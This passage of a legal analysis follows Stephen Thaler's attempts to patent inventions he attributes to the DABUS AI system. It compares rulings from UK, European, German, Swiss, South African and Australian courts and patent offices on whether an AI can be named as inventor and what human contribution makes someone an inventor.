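After the Supreme Court's ruling, Abbott said it was now up to Parliament to change the law. He predicted in Law360's *AI Can't Be Patent Inventor, Top UK Court Rules* that, until then, disputes would be about how much a human must contribute to an invention made with AI.

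### Thaler names himself

Kitchin's judgment for the UK Supreme Court left open the possibility that future applicants, and perhaps Thaler, could obtain patents by naming themselves as inventors. Kitchin wrote that Thaler had never argued that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool". If Thaler had argued this, the outcome "might well have been different". Two days after the judgment, on 22 December 2023, Thaler filed a Form 7 that named himself as the inventor.

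The original applications were no longer pending by then, so Thaler used the combined international application, which had entered the British system in April 2021. The office had again demanded a human inventor. On 10 May 2022, two weeks before the office ruled against that application, he filed a divisional application, which is one split off from an earlier application, called the parent. A divisional keeps the parent's date if the applicant files it while the parent is still pending. On his first form for the divisional, Thaler identified no person as the inventor. That July he filed a replacement form, with a letter stating that he did not believe he was the inventor in the sense the Act requires.

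The December 2023 form contradicted both, as well as the papers Thaler filed with it, which Tappin quotes. On a new first page, Thaler stated that DABUS had "conceived autonomously" the inventions in the application. In an addendum, he wrote that he owned, built, trained and used the machine, but was "not an inventor under traditional criteria".

Andrew Bushell, acting for the office, refused the divisional application in August 2024, and Tappin dismissed Thaler's appeal on 1 September 2025. Bushell had identified four issues, two of which came before the court.

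| Issue | Patent office, 2024 | High Court, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Thaler file the divisional in time to keep the parent's date? | No | No |
| If so, had the time for putting it in order run out? | Not decided | Not before the court |
| Could the office accept the late form naming Thaler? | Perhaps, but there was little point | Not before the court |
| Did that form satisfy section 13? | No | No |

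### When did the parent application die?

The question of timing could have defeated the divisional by itself. Thaler had to file a valid statement of inventorship for the parent by 16 June 2021, two months after it entered the British system. Since he never did, the office argued that the parent had ended the next day, almost eleven months before he filed the divisional. Thaler argued that it remained pending until the office ruled on it in May 2022. The parent had already been public for some time, so if the divisional could not keep the parent's date, that publication would very probably show that his inventions were no longer new.

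Tappin agreed with the office. Under section 13, an application lapses when the applicant fails to meet the requirement, without anyone having to make a decision. If it lapsed only after the office had ruled, the date would depend on how busy the office was, and applicants could delay it by demanding a hearing.

Thaler also invoked the Human Rights Act 1998, which requires courts, where possible, to read statutes in a way that protects people's possessions. He argued that a patent application is personal property and that the office's reading of the law took his away. Tappin answered that the property had conditions attached from the start, so an applicant who loses it by failing to meet one has not been deprived of anything he was entitled to keep.

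His reading of the section is persuasive, but the office had acted as though the parent application was still pending. In August 2021 it told Thaler that he had until October to file a statement, and its register later recorded that the parent application ended on 25 May 2022. Thaler's lawyers at first argued that these messages had misled him into waiting. They dropped the argument at the hearing after Tappin questioned whether an office's conduct could override a statute, but they reserved the right to ask the office to correct its error.

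### Why the new form failed

Thaler's most promising evidence was an exchange during the Supreme Court hearing. Kitchin asked Stuart Baran, the patent office's barrister, whether the office would have objected to the application proceeding in Thaler's name. Baran said that if the office had received a form naming Thaler, "there would have been no objection, we wouldn't be here today". The office does not "check the electoral roll" to see whether the named person exists, and it does not ask whether that person really made the invention.

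Thaler took this to mean that he was entitled to name himself. Kitchin's question gives that reading some support, because it began "knowing what we know now", which suggests he was asking about an office that already knew about DABUS. But Baran's answer described an ordinary form with nothing on it to raise doubts. Bushell understood it that way, and so did Tappin, who said Abbott was right not to press the suggestion that the office would have accepted any form with Thaler's name on it.

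Tappin then asked whether the office can ever reject a form that names a human being. He imagined an applicant who lists himself and a Dr X as the inventors, but adds that Dr X, his employee, devised the invention. The office can see from the applicant's own words, without investigating, that he is not an inventor. Thaler had done much the same when he put his own name in the box and explained in the addendum that DABUS had conceived the inventions. Tappin therefore concluded from the papers of 22 December 2023 alone that Thaler's statement was "obviously defective". He left open whether the office may also consider what an applicant has said in other applications.

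Thaler said the Supreme Court had changed his understanding of the law but not his belief about the facts. Tappin found this hard to follow, because the court had confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor but had not changed what makes a person an inventor.

Abbott's better argument was that British courts had never said what a person must do to count as the inventor of something an AI system generates. It might be enough to train the system, set it running, own it, or be the first to see the value of its output. If the law was that uncertain, Thaler could reasonably believe he qualified. Abbott also cited American guidance, and German and Swiss rulings that had accepted Thaler as an inventor. Tappin replied that those were based on different statutes and that this was not the occasion to settle the question.

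He could avoid it because of what Thaler had written. The addendum described Thaler as the owner, builder, trainer and user of DABUS, which covers most of Abbott's list. If Thaler had stopped there, the office would have had trouble calling his claim obviously defective. But he also denied being an inventor by the usual criteria, and said that the machine, not a person, had recognised what was new about the inventions.

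Thaler complained that he was being penalised for his openness, as Birss had warned in 2021. Tappin agreed that an applicant who named himself and kept quiet about the AI would have met no objection. He suggested that a duty to disclose AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, but said that this was not a matter for him. Without such a duty, the British rule mainly affects applicants who volunteer that a machine did the work. This is a weakness in the rule, but a judge could not fix it by accepting a form that contradicts itself.

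### The refusal of permission to appeal

Thaler changed lawyers and asked for permission to go to the Court of Appeal. Tappin refused on 21 November 2025, describing the grounds of appeal as "lengthy and in places incoherent or misconceived". The new lawyers mainly argued that the office may look only at Form 7 itself, not at anything the applicant attaches to it. They cited no authority for this, and nobody had argued it at the hearing.

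They also argued that whoever devises a computer program is the inventor of anything the program invents. They defined an inventor as the person who caused something new to be made, and admitted that this definition was "gnomic". The argument reversed the position Thaler had taken before the same office in 2019, and Tappin saw no real prospect of it succeeding.

Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal itself for permission. Lambert (2025), in *The End of DABUS?*, thought this "may not be an entirely forlorn cause", given the strength of Birss's dissent there in 2021. That seems optimistic, because the Supreme Court has since rejected Birss's reading of section 13 and the Court of Appeal must follow it. There appears to be no published report that Thaler renewed his request in 2026, but such requests attract little attention because the Court of Appeal usually deals with them on paper.

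## How did the European Patent Office, Germany and Switzerland answer?

The European Patent Office (EPO), Germany and Switzerland all refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, but said that a person can be the inventor of something an AI system helped to produce. Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Thaler name himself as the inventor on his application, with a note about DABUS, and a Swiss court ordered the Swiss patent office to name him as the inventor. The EPO rejected every version of his application, mostly because he kept writing that DABUS had made the invention.

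The EPO grants patents for its member states under a treaty, the European Patent Convention. Germany and Switzerland are members but also grant national patents under their own laws, so Thaler could apply there separately. He made similar requests each time, most of them auxiliary requests, which a court considers only if the main request fails.

| Inventor Thaler asked to name | European Patent Office | Germany | Switzerland |
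|---|---|---|---|
| DABUS | Refused, 2021 | Refused | Refused |
| Nobody | Refused, 2021 | Refused | Refused |
| Thaler, with a statement that DABUS made the invention | Refused, 2026 | Refused | Not requested |
| Thaler, who caused DABUS to make it | Refused, 2026 | Accepted | Not requested |
| Thaler, with no mention of DABUS | Too late, 2026 | Not requested | Accepted |

### The first European applications

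Neither of Thaler's 2018 applications to the EPO named an inventor. In July 2019 he named DABUS and claimed the patents as its employer. Nine days later he claimed them as its successor in title, meaning someone who takes over a right from its earlier holder. He also attached a statement that machines have no legal personality and cannot own property, which was accurate but undermined both claims.

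The EPO refused both applications on 27 January 2020. The EPO's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021) recounts that it did so because an inventor must be a natural person and because a machine can be neither an employee nor the source of a right. The refusal came about three weeks too early, since Thaler had until mid-February to name somebody else. The EPO's Legal Board of Appeal later called the early refusal unjustified but let it stand because Thaler kept naming DABUS in his appeal.

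On 21 December 2021, the Board dismissed the appeal over the container, in the decision usually called J 8/20, and decided the beacon case in the EPO's *J 0009/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* (2021). It issued its written reasons in the container case only on 5 July 2022, according to the EPO's *Press Communiqué of 6 July 2022 on decision J 8/20* (2022). Thaler had failed to pay two fees, so the container application had legally lapsed by the time the Board ruled, and the Board did not have to give reasons until the EPO revived the application in April 2022.

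Under Article 60 of the Convention, only the inventor or a successor in title can have the right to a European patent. The Board reasoned that the inventor must therefore be able to hold rights, which means being a person with legal capacity. It added that dictionaries define an inventor as a person, and that the rules on naming inventors exist mainly to protect the inventor's rights and to show who is entitled to the patent, purposes that naming a machine does not serve.

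Thaler argued, as he had in Britain, that the drafters had only assumed that inventors would be human. The Board answered that the word "inventor" ordinarily means a person. He also argued that the public has a right to know how an invention came about. This argument was weak under the Convention, because inventors can ask the EPO not to publish even their names.

"Legal capacity" is a wider term than "natural person", since companies have it too. The Just Patent Law blog's *T 0528/25 - DABUS (II)* (2026) suggests that the term may leave a narrow opening for AI inventors if some country one day lets AI systems hold rights. The opening would be very narrow, because the EPO's rules require the inventor's family name, given names and place of residence, and a country would first have to give machines a legal status that Thaler himself says they should not have.

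### Why nobody could own an invention without an inventor

In September 2021 Thaler added an auxiliary request that named no inventor. He stated on a new form that DABUS had conceived the container autonomously and that he had the right to the patent "by virtue of being the owner and creator of DABUS".

The Board accepted part of Thaler's argument. The duty to name an inventor exists for the inventor's benefit, so it arguably falls away when no human inventor exists. But Article 81 of the Convention also requires an applicant who is not the inventor to state where his right to the patent comes from, and Article 60 recognises only the inventor as a source. Thaler said that he owned DABUS, but he could be its successor only if the machine had held a right that passed to him.

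Thaler pointed out that British law lets people acquire the right to an invention in other ways. The Board replied that those ways apply to British patents, not European ones. It considered only whether his claim, if true, would fit Article 60, and said it was not judging whether the claim was true. The majority of the British Court of Appeal had taken much the same approach three months earlier.

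The Board acknowledged that this reasoning leaves a gap. It agreed with Thaler that how an invention came about seems to play no role in whether it is patentable. An invention that a machine made alone might therefore qualify for a patent that nobody has the right to apply for. The Board considered closing the gap by dropping the statement about the origin of the right, which only informs the public and which the EPO barely checks. It decided that this would mean ignoring a requirement of the Convention, and that any change was up to the lawmakers.

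The Board also doubted that the gap mattered in practice, because it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor. The Artificial Inventor Project's *European Patent Office Legal Board of Appeal Issues Decision in J08/20 DABUS* described this as a "path forward", but the Board had not held that a user or owner is an inventor.

### Germany

Thaler applied to the German Patent and Trade Mark Office for the container on 17 October 2019, and it refused because he had named a machine. He appealed to the Federal Patent Court with four requests:

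1. to name DABUS as the inventor, "c/o Stephen L. Thaler, PhD";
2. failing that, to declare that he did not have to name an inventor;
3. failing that, to name Thaler and add to the description of the container that an artificial intelligence called DABUS had created it;
4. failing that, to name "Stephen L. Thaler, PhD, who caused the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention".

On 11 November 2021 the German Federal Patent Court (Bundespatentgericht) rejected the first three requests and accepted the fourth. It explained in *11 W (pat) 5/21* (2021) that German law requires the inventor's name in order to recognise *Erfinderehre*, the honour due to an inventor, and that a machine has no claim to this honour. The judges saw no gap in the law that they could fill by extending the word "inventor" to AI. They accepted the fourth request because the form named a human being in the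 right box and the rules did not forbid extra information.

A different panel of the same court dismissed Thaler's appeal over the beacon on 21 June 2023 but allowed him to appeal further (Bundespatentgericht, 2023). By then the container case was before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The president of the patent office had appealed to have the fourth request rejected, and Thaler had appealed to have one of the first three allowed. The court dismissed both appeals on 11 June 2024.

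In *DABUS* (2024), Germany's Federal Court of Justice said that being an inventor is partly a matter of fact, because the inventor has found a technical solution, and partly a legal position, because the inventor acquires the right to the patent and a personal right to recognition. A machine can hold neither right. The court stated more clearly than the EPO that these rights can first arise only in a natural person, not in a company or other organisation.

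Thaler argued that this forced him to make a false statement, even though German applicants must tell the patent office the truth. The court disagreed, reasoning that an AI system's large contribution does not rule out a human one, so he could honestly name a person even if he believed DABUS had done most of the work.

The court set a low threshold for the human contribution. It is enough that the contribution "significantly influenced the overall success", even if it was not inventive in itself. In earlier cases about human teams, the court had excluded only contributions that made no difference to the solution and those made on another person's instructions.

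But the judges declined to say what meets this threshold when AI is involved. They listed candidates without choosing between them: making or owning the system, programming it or training it on particular data, starting the search that led to the invention, and checking and selecting its results. The Artificial Inventor Project overstates the ruling when it says that a human inventor "need only cause an invention to be made". The court accepted this wording on a form, but added that nobody can check during the application whether the legal view behind it is correct. Anyone who claims to be the true inventor has to bring a separate case.

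The court could leave the threshold open because it believed that somebody would always meet it. It wrote that, on current scientific knowledge, no system looks for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. It cited a handful of legal publications and a 2019 study on inventorship, but had no evidence about DABUS itself. Better AI would hardly refute the court's claim, because people still build the systems and switch them on. It is much harder to say whether doing so *significantly* influences a particular invention.

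### Why one German wording worked and the other did not

Thaler's third and fourth requests both named him and mentioned DABUS. The third would have added a sentence to the patent's description saying that DABUS created the container. The court could not tell from this whether he meant that DABUS was his tool or that the name on the form was wrong, and German law requires a clear and consistent statement of who the inventor is. The rules also allowed only minor corrections to the description at that stage.

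In the fourth request, Thaler acts and DABUS is the means he used. The court (Bundesgerichtshof, 2024) called the reference to DABUS legally irrelevant but said this was no reason to reject the application. The English translation published by Thaler's side uses the word "prompted" for what he did to DABUS, which might suggest typing an instruction into a chatbot. The court's German verb was *veranlassen*, which means to cause or induce. The court did not find that Thaler had given DABUS any particular instruction.

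The case then went back to the patent office for examination, so Thaler had won the right to continue his application but not a patent. He holds a German utility model from 2022, according to the Artificial Inventor Project. A utility model is a shorter-lived right that the office registers without checking whether the invention is new or inventive.

### Switzerland

Thaler's Swiss application of 13 April 2021 covered the container and the beacon. The Swiss patent office refused it in March 2024. He appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which held a public hearing that October and ruled on 26 June 2025. Baker McKenzie calls the ruling the first Swiss court decision to deal explicitly with AI inventorship.

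The Swiss Patents Act does not define "inventor", so in *B-2532/2024* (2025) the Bundesverwaltungsgericht looked at the surrounding rules and the Act's history. The rules require the inventor's first name, surname and domicile, and let the right to a patent pass to heirs. The German text of 1954 referred to "the person of the inventor", and when Parliament shortened the phrase in 1976, it gave no sign of wanting to allow non-human inventors.

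The court accepted that the lawmakers had not had AI in mind, and it found Thaler's request to read the old law in the light of new technology understandable. But people still take part when AI is used to invent, and the court thought that they deserve the recognition and perhaps the patent. It also cited a government report from February 2025 that found no need to change patent law because of AI. The court rejected the request to name nobody because the Act says that the applicant must name the inventor.

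The court then considered Thaler's request to be named as the inventor himself, which he based on owning DABUS. It did not accept ownership as grounds, because paying for the means to invent something does not make someone its inventor. It then looked at what people do when they use AI, and found that Swiss and German scholars disagree about which activity makes someone the inventor. Some say the inventor is the person who assembles the data and designs how to collect it, others say it is the user who gives the system a problem to solve, and most say it is the person who recognises the output as a patentable invention.

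The judges found the majority view understandable, since patent law concerns the result, not how somebody reached it. People can patent things they discover by accident. But the court did not adopt that view as a general test. It said the question could remain largely open, because a person who influences the system through several relevant contributions is very likely at least a co-inventor.

The patent office and Thaler agreed that he had helped to provide the data and train DABUS, but disagreed about whether he had done more. The office said that DABUS could not have made the invention without further human input, but did not say what that input was. Thaler cited his own 2021 paper to argue that DABUS did not need a user to give it a problem. The court did not decide who was right. Instead, it relied on a written statement of October 2024, in which Thaler explained that DABUS had turned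 its chains of ideas into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". The judges concluded from this that he had recognised the text as an invention that could be protected.

The conclusion is reasonable, because people who send a text to their patent attorneys usually suspect that it describes something patentable. But the court based it on one clause and did not explain how to reconcile it with Thaler's statements elsewhere that DABUS had recognised the invention.

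The judgment also left a problem of timing. The court agreed with the patent office that the deadline for naming an inventor had long passed when Thaler first offered his own name in August 2021, and that he could no longer depart from the original entry. But it then ordered the office to correct that entry and name him. In Britain, a missed deadline was enough by itself to defeat his later application.

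The court held that Thaler had won one-sixth of his case, since he got only his third choice, and made him pay 3,500 of the 4,200 francs in court costs. The patent office had to resume its examination with Thaler as the inventor. Either side could have appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, but the office did not, according to the Artificial Inventor Project. The Project lists Switzerland among its successes, although the court ordered only an examination and there appears to be no report of a patent since.

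### Thaler tries the German wording in Europe

Thaler also acted on a hint in J 8/20. He split off a new European application for the container from the old one and, on 22 December 2023, filed a form naming himself as the inventor. He attached the same addendum as in Britain, crediting DABUS with the invention. The EPO refused this application in November 2024, and a second board dismissed his appeal on 5 February 2026, in T 0528/25.

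The EPO Boards of Appeal agreed with the German and Swiss courts that a person can be the inventor when AI does much of the work, but refused to say how much that person must contribute. They rejected Thaler's form and addendum because the two contradicted each other, so the EPO could not tell whom he was naming as inventor. The British High Court had rejected the same combination for the same reason five months earlier, and the Artificial Inventor Project reports that the Court of Appeal has since refused to hear that case.

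Thaler had prepared several fallbacks, and in two of them he wrote that he had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention. The board thought that whoever conceives an invention is its inventor, so this wording still implied that DABUS was the inventor. The board also doubted that "conceive" was a fair translation of the German *generieren*, to generate. Thaler had already filed the German sentence with his grounds of appeal to avoid misunderstanding.

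That also failed, because of the form he put it on. The EPO provides Form 1002 for applicants who are not the inventor, or not the only one. The board said that a mention of DABUS on that form could mean that the machine was a second inventor. The German form is for all applicants, and Thaler had also stated on it that the inventor and the applicant were the same person. The distinction is thin, because the board accepted that Thaler's name alone on Form 1002 might have been unobjectionable, and the German sentence is equally clear about who caused what on either form.

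His last fallback would probably have worked if he had filed it earlier. On 12 January 2026, less than four weeks before the hearing, he filed a form with only his own name and no addendum. The board acknowledged that this seemed to solve the problem but refused to consider the form because it came too late. The chairman of the examining division had twice invited him to file a new request in 2024, and he had declined both times. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* concludes that an applicant must name a human inventor without adding commentary that contradicts the name. The Just Patent Law blog notes that Thaler has already filed another divisional application, so he may get another chance to do so.

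### Is recognising an invention enough?

The German court decided what Thaler may write on the form and left it to him to judge whether he had contributed enough to be the inventor, whereas the Swiss court decided that he had. Under the German standard, a single contribution suffices if it significantly influenced the result, while the Swiss court added up several contributions, the last of which was recognising the invention.

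Summaries of the Swiss test differ. Lenz & Staehelin's *AI cannot be an inventor* reports that the court considered Thaler's role in recognising the output sufficient. The Federal Administrative Court's own press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), gives a stricter test, in which the person must also have contributed substantially to the AI process and applied for the patent. The press release is closer to the judgment, which relied on Thaler's contributions as a whole.

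There is good reason not to treat recognising an invention as enough to make someone its inventor, since patent attorneys do this for a living. If a chemist shows her attorney a list of compounds and he is the first to see that one of them is patentable, nobody would call him its inventor. The Swiss judgment quotes a 2018 definition under which an inventor both recognises the inventive idea and develops it creatively into a technical instruction, so someone who only reads a finished description meets at most the first requirement.

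Defenders of the majority view can reply that the chemist's case already has an inventor, whereas an invention made by a machine has no rival human claimant. They can also point to accidental discoveries. A technician who spills a chemical and notices that it has hardened into a useful plastic is the inventor of that plastic, although the mixing was accidental, because there was no invention until someone noticed the result. The EPO board reasoned similarly when it described identifying an invention's novelty and importance as an inventor's core work.

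How far this helps depends on what the AI system delivers. If it produces ten thousand untested designs and an engineer sees that one of them solves a problem, she has done much the same as the technician. If it delivers a single design and explains what is new about it and what it is good for, she has very little left to recognise. Thaler says DABUS worked in the second way. If so, his recognition counts for little, and the Swiss result has to rest on the data and the training, which he says were only general.

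The German standard has the opposite weakness, because it could count too many people as inventors. Whoever trains an AI system significantly influences everything it later produces. Thaler built, trained, owned and used DABUS and received its output, so neither court had to decide which of these roles makes someone an inventor. When a drug company rents an AI system from a software firm, different people hold these roles. A broad reading of the German standard could make the software firm's engineers co-inventors of every drug the system finds, while most of the scholars the Swiss court cited would choose the chemist who read the output.

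## Why did South Africa grant a patent, and why did Australia say yes and then no?

In July 2021 South Africa granted Thaler a patent naming DABUS as the inventor because its patent office checks only the paperwork. Nobody there ruled on whether a machine can invent. Two days later an Australian judge became the first in any country to decide that question in Thaler's favour. Five appeal judges reversed his decision in April 2022. Australia's highest court refused to hear Thaler's appeal that November, mainly because both sides had agreed from the start that Thaler was not the inventor.

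### The South African patent

The Companies and Intellectual Property Commission, which runs South Africa's patent office, accepted the application on 24 June 2021, according to IPWatchdog's *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination* (2021), and granted patent 2021/03242 on 28 July. Adams & Adams' *South African Patent Office's Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention* (2021) reported that the inventor's entry reads "DABUS", followed by a note that an artificial intelligence generated the invention autonomously. Thaler had used the combined international application, whose title covers both the food container and the beacon, though many accounts describe the patent as one on the container.

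The Commission did not explain its decision at the time, according to The Conversation's *In a world first, South Africa grants a patent*. The usual explanation is that South Africa carries out only a formal examination. The IPKat's *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (2021) noted that in such a system, naming the inventor is one of the formalities that put an application well on its way to being granted. This explanation is incomplete, because the American, British and European offices refused DABUS on formal grounds, before anybody examined the inventions. IT-Online similarly called the lack of substantive examination irrelevant and wrote that even the formal check seemed to have been lacking.

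Spoor & Fisher's *DABUS the rise of the inventive machines*, by two South African patent attorneys, examines the papers Thaler filed. The South African Patents Act requires an applicant who is not the inventor to prove his right to apply. The standard form states that the applicant acquired this right by assignment from the inventor, but someone had struck out that phrase on Thaler's form. Striking it out was more candid than signing an assignment on DABUS's behalf, as Thaler had done in the United States. But although he filed a declaration identifying DABUS as the inventor, he filed none explaining why the patent should go to him.

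A 2009 directive may explain how the application got through. It excuses an applicant from proving an assignment if the same applicant is named on both the international application and the earlier one it is based on, as Thaler is. Spoor & Fisher argue that the directive covers only changes of applicant, since the registrar has no power to waive a requirement of the Act, and conclude that the office should have rejected the application. Adams & Adams' *AI as Inventor Article* argues that the registrar had to accept it because it was formally compliant. Spoor & Fisher have the better argument. The registrar can decide what counts as proof, but the Act requires some proof, and they found none in the file.

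### What the patent is worth

The patent entitles Thaler to stop others from using the inventions in South Africa, in principle until September 2039. It is less secure than a patent from an office that examines inventions, because third parties can still challenge it in the South African court, as Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* points out. A challenger could rely on the missing proof or on the Act's use of "him" for the inventor. It may be easier to challenge the inventions themselves, given the older German document on interlocking containers and the Indian finding that the claims lacked an inventive step.

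There appears to be no published report of anyone challenging the South African patent, and few people would have a reason to unless Thaler tried to enforce it. Mukwevho and Oriakhogba wrote in *Situating liability for patent infringement by Artificial Intelligence Systems in South Africa* (2024) that South Africa "remains the only country" to have granted a patent on an application naming an AI system as inventor. South African patents lapse if the owner stops paying renewal fees, and published accounts of the case do not mention whether Thaler has kept paying, so it is uncertain whether the patent is still in force.

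The grant has almost no value as a precedent, because the office gave no reasons that another court could follow.

### Was the grant right in South African law?

Thaldar and Naidoo (2021), two legal scholars at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argued in *AI inventorship: The right decision?* that the grant was legally correct "whether intentional or not". South African courts interpret statutes by their purpose, and a 2018 government policy describes intellectual property as a way to promote innovation, research and economic growth. In their view, patents on machine-made inventions would serve those aims, so "inventor" should include AI systems. They added that the Act does not limit proof of title to an assignment, which leaves room for a claim based on owning the machine.

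They also answered the European Patent Office's argument that an inventor must be able to hold rights. If a human inventor dies before anyone applies for the patent, the application must still name the dead person, who can no longer hold any rights. This example doesn't help much, because the inventor was alive and able to hold the right when the invention was made, so the estate has something to inherit, while DABUS never had a right to pass on.

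Even if Thaldar and Naidoo read the Act correctly, the defect that Spoor & Fisher found remains, because Thaler would still have had to file something showing that he owned DABUS. Thaldar and Naidoo also relied heavily on the new Australian judgment, writing that it had vindicated the South African office. The appeal judges overturned that judgment less than five months after the article appeared.

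Other scholars were more cautious. In *DABUS gains territory in South Africa and Australia*, Oriakhogba (2021) asked whether recognising AI inventors without first reforming patent law and policy would undermine the law.

### How the question reached an Australian judge

Thaler's international application entered the Australian system on 9 September 2020. A regulation requires applicants who take this route to provide "the name of the inventor". In February 2021 the Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided that naming DABUS did not satisfy the regulation, so the application lapsed. The government added this requirement only in 2015. People who apply directly in Australia face no equivalent rule, although the form has a space for the inventor's name.

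The Deputy Commissioner accepted that the everyday meaning of "inventor" might have changed to include machines. His objection was to section 15(1) of the Patents Act 1990, under which Australia may grant a patent only to a person who:

- (a) is the inventor;
- (b) would, once the patent is granted, be entitled to have it assigned to them;
- (c) derives title to the invention from the inventor or from a person in group (b);
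- (d) is the legal representative of a dead person in one of the other groups.

He thought that if the inventor was a machine, nobody could fit any of these descriptions. Thaler asked the Federal Court of Australia to review the decision, and Justice Beach ruled for him on 30 July 2021 in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021).

### Can the word "inventor" describe a machine?

Beach began with the word "inventor", which the Act does not define. It is an agent noun, a noun for whoever or whatever performs an action. Many agent nouns, such as "dishwasher" and "lawnmower", apply to things. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and came to mean a machine once machines could calculate. Beach reasoned that "inventor" can change in the same way.

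The Commissioner of Patents relied on dictionaries that define an inventor as "someone who invents". Beach replied that dictionaries record past usage, so none needed an entry for "something that invents" until such a thing existed. The definition covers people, but he thought it a fallacy to infer that the word covers nothing else.

This is a good answer to the dictionary definitions, and it shows that "inventor" *can* apply to a machine, but not that it does in the Patents Act. "Voter" is an agent noun too, and a law about voters would not cover a machine that filled in ballot papers. "Computer" changed its meaning because people started using it differently, and the Deputy Commissioner had pointed out that he had no evidence of a similar change for "inventor".

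Beach therefore needed support from the rest of the Act. He found no provision that expressly excludes machines. Like two British appeal judges that September, he held that the test for an inventive step does not depend on the real inventor's thoughts. A few sections are written as if the inventor is a person, including one that exempts inventors from a ban on patent officials acquiring patents. Beach thought these sections do not apply when the inventor is a machine.

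He also cited a 2015 High Court case about a patent on a human gene, in which the judges said the idea of what can be patented must widen as science develops. He argued that if the meaning of "invention" can evolve, it makes little sense to keep the meaning of "inventor" fixed.

### What are patents for?

Beach's third argument was based on the Act's purpose. Under section 2A, the patent system should promote "economic wellbeing through technological innovation". He thought that recognising machine inventors would encourage people to build creative machines, and that without patents, owners might keep the machines' inventions secret.

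Much of this came from Abbott, and Beach quoted his 2016 article at length. In Abbott's example, somebody tells an AI system to design a phone battery that lasts twice as long, and the system produces a complete report. If only a human can be the inventor, the inventor might be whoever first notices that the design is good, who could be an intern or a visitor to the house. The example exposes a weakness in treating recognition as invention, as most of the scholars cited by the Swiss court do. But it supports changing the law at least as much as it supports reading the existing law differently.

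Section 2A also gives Beach less support than he suggested. Its second sentence says the system balances the interests of "producers, owners and users of technology and the public". A new kind of patent helps owners at the expense of users, so a court cannot tell from the clause alone whether Australia should have it. Beach had no evidence on the economic effects. He illustrated the importance of AI with several pages on drug research, taken from a report that neither side had submitted.

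Beach was more sceptical about DABUS than his conclusion implies. He called it "semi-autonomous" and declined to adopt Thaler's claim that it thinks like a person. According to the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment, people first taught DABUS basic concepts, for instance by grouping "money" with "currency" and "capital". It then offered ideas for "human approval or disapproval" before it ran freely. The judgment also describes the hot buttons, the modules that mark an idea as important, as "predetermined". If this account is accurate, people had more influence over which ideas DABUS marked as important than Thaler's statements in Britain suggest, but nobody tested the account in court.

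### How could Thaler get title from a machine?

Beach agreed with the Commissioner that DABUS could not apply for a patent, own one or assign one. But he thought the Commissioner had confused who can invent with who can own a patent. Thaler could still be the owner if he belonged to group (b) or (c) of section 15(1).

For group (c), Beach focused on the word "derives", which ordinarily means to obtain from a source. He reasoned that Thaler could derive title from DABUS even if DABUS had never held it, because Thaler owned and controlled the machine and possessed the invention as soon as the machine produced it. Beach compared this to owning the offspring of one's animals. The British Court of Appeal rejected that accession argument seven weeks later.

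His argument for group (b) was more original, and resembled Lord Justice Birss's later example of the burglar. If a thief patented the invention, Thaler could demand that the thief assign the patent to him. Thaler would therefore be entitled to an assignment, even though the inventor had assigned nothing.

The argument for group (c) has a gap, because the Act refers to deriving "title" from the inventor, and it is strange to say that Thaler got title from something that had none. Beach answered that "from" only indicates where the invention started. That reading is possible, but it makes the phrase mean little more than getting hold of the invention. Beach himself accepted that receiving an invention is not enough on its own, so his argument also had to rely on Thaler's ownership of the machine.

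Beach described his conclusions on title as provisional, because the office did not have to decide who was entitled to a patent until it was ready to grant one. His order sent the application back to the Deputy Commissioner for examination, so Thaler still had no patent. Beach added that if the regulation did require a human name, he would read it as asking for "the name of a human inventor (if applicable)", which would have let Thaler leave the space blank.

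### The appeal judges start from a human inventor

The Commissioner announced an appeal within weeks, according to the Australian legal blog IPwars (2021). The Full Court, the appeal bench of the Federal Court, heard it on 9 February 2022 with five judges instead of the usual three. The patent law blog Patentology (2022) took the larger panel as a sign that the court considered the question especially important.

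Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled unanimously against Thaler on 13 April 2022, in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler*. They asked what "inventor" means in section 15(1), which sets out who is entitled to a patent, because the regulation exists to show who has that entitlement. They did not dispute that "inventor" is an agent noun, and they did not discuss the point in their own analysis.

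Beach had treated the four groups as alternatives, so Thaler could qualify under (b) or (c) even if nobody fitted (a). The Full Court read them as a chain that starts with (a), where the inventor is "a person". The judges took this to mean a human being, although "person" in Australian statutes usually includes companies. They reasoned that the first assignment in group (b) must come from the inventor in (a), since something without a legal identity cannot assign anything. They also read "the inventor" in group (c) as the same inventor, because Parliament is unlikely to have used one word in two senses within a few lines.

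This reading also deals with the stolen invention, though the judges did not say so. An employer can recover a patent from a thief because an employee made the invention and the employer has a right to the employee's work, so the employer's claim still depends on a human inventor.

The history of the Act supports the Full Court. The Patents Acts of 1903 and 1952 let people apply if they were the "actual inventor" or had acquired the right from the inventor, directly or indirectly. When the government introduced what became the 1990 Act, it explained that a patent could go only to the inventor or to "a person deriving rights from the inventor". Nothing suggested that the government wanted to break this link. As in Britain, the history was probably stronger evidence than the dictionaries.

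The judges were less convincing on the gene case that Beach had cited. They quoted a different passage, in which the High Court said that an invention must be "something brought about by human action". But the High Court was contrasting human work with nature and was not considering machines, because the dispute was about whether a gene sequence is made or merely discovered. The Federal Court judges acknowledged that earlier cases had only assumed a human inventor, because the question had not come up.

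They also criticised how Beach had used the statute's purpose, warning that a court must not decide which policy is desirable and then call it the purpose of the statute. They agreed that the policy questions needed attention "with some urgency", but left them to others. They did not need to rule on whether Thaler owned DABUS's output because they had decided that an inventor must be human.

The judges rejected the assumption, which had influenced Beach, that an invention made by an AI system would be unpatentable unless the system could be its inventor. They said that whether somebody is an inventor is a question of law, which the parties cannot settle by agreement. In their words, it "remains undecided" whether these inventions had a human inventor. If someone had raised the question, the court might have had to consider that Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in DABUS's code and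 paid the running costs. Those facts look like weak grounds for calling him the inventor, and the Swiss court later held that ownership is not enough.

### Why the High Court refused to hear the case

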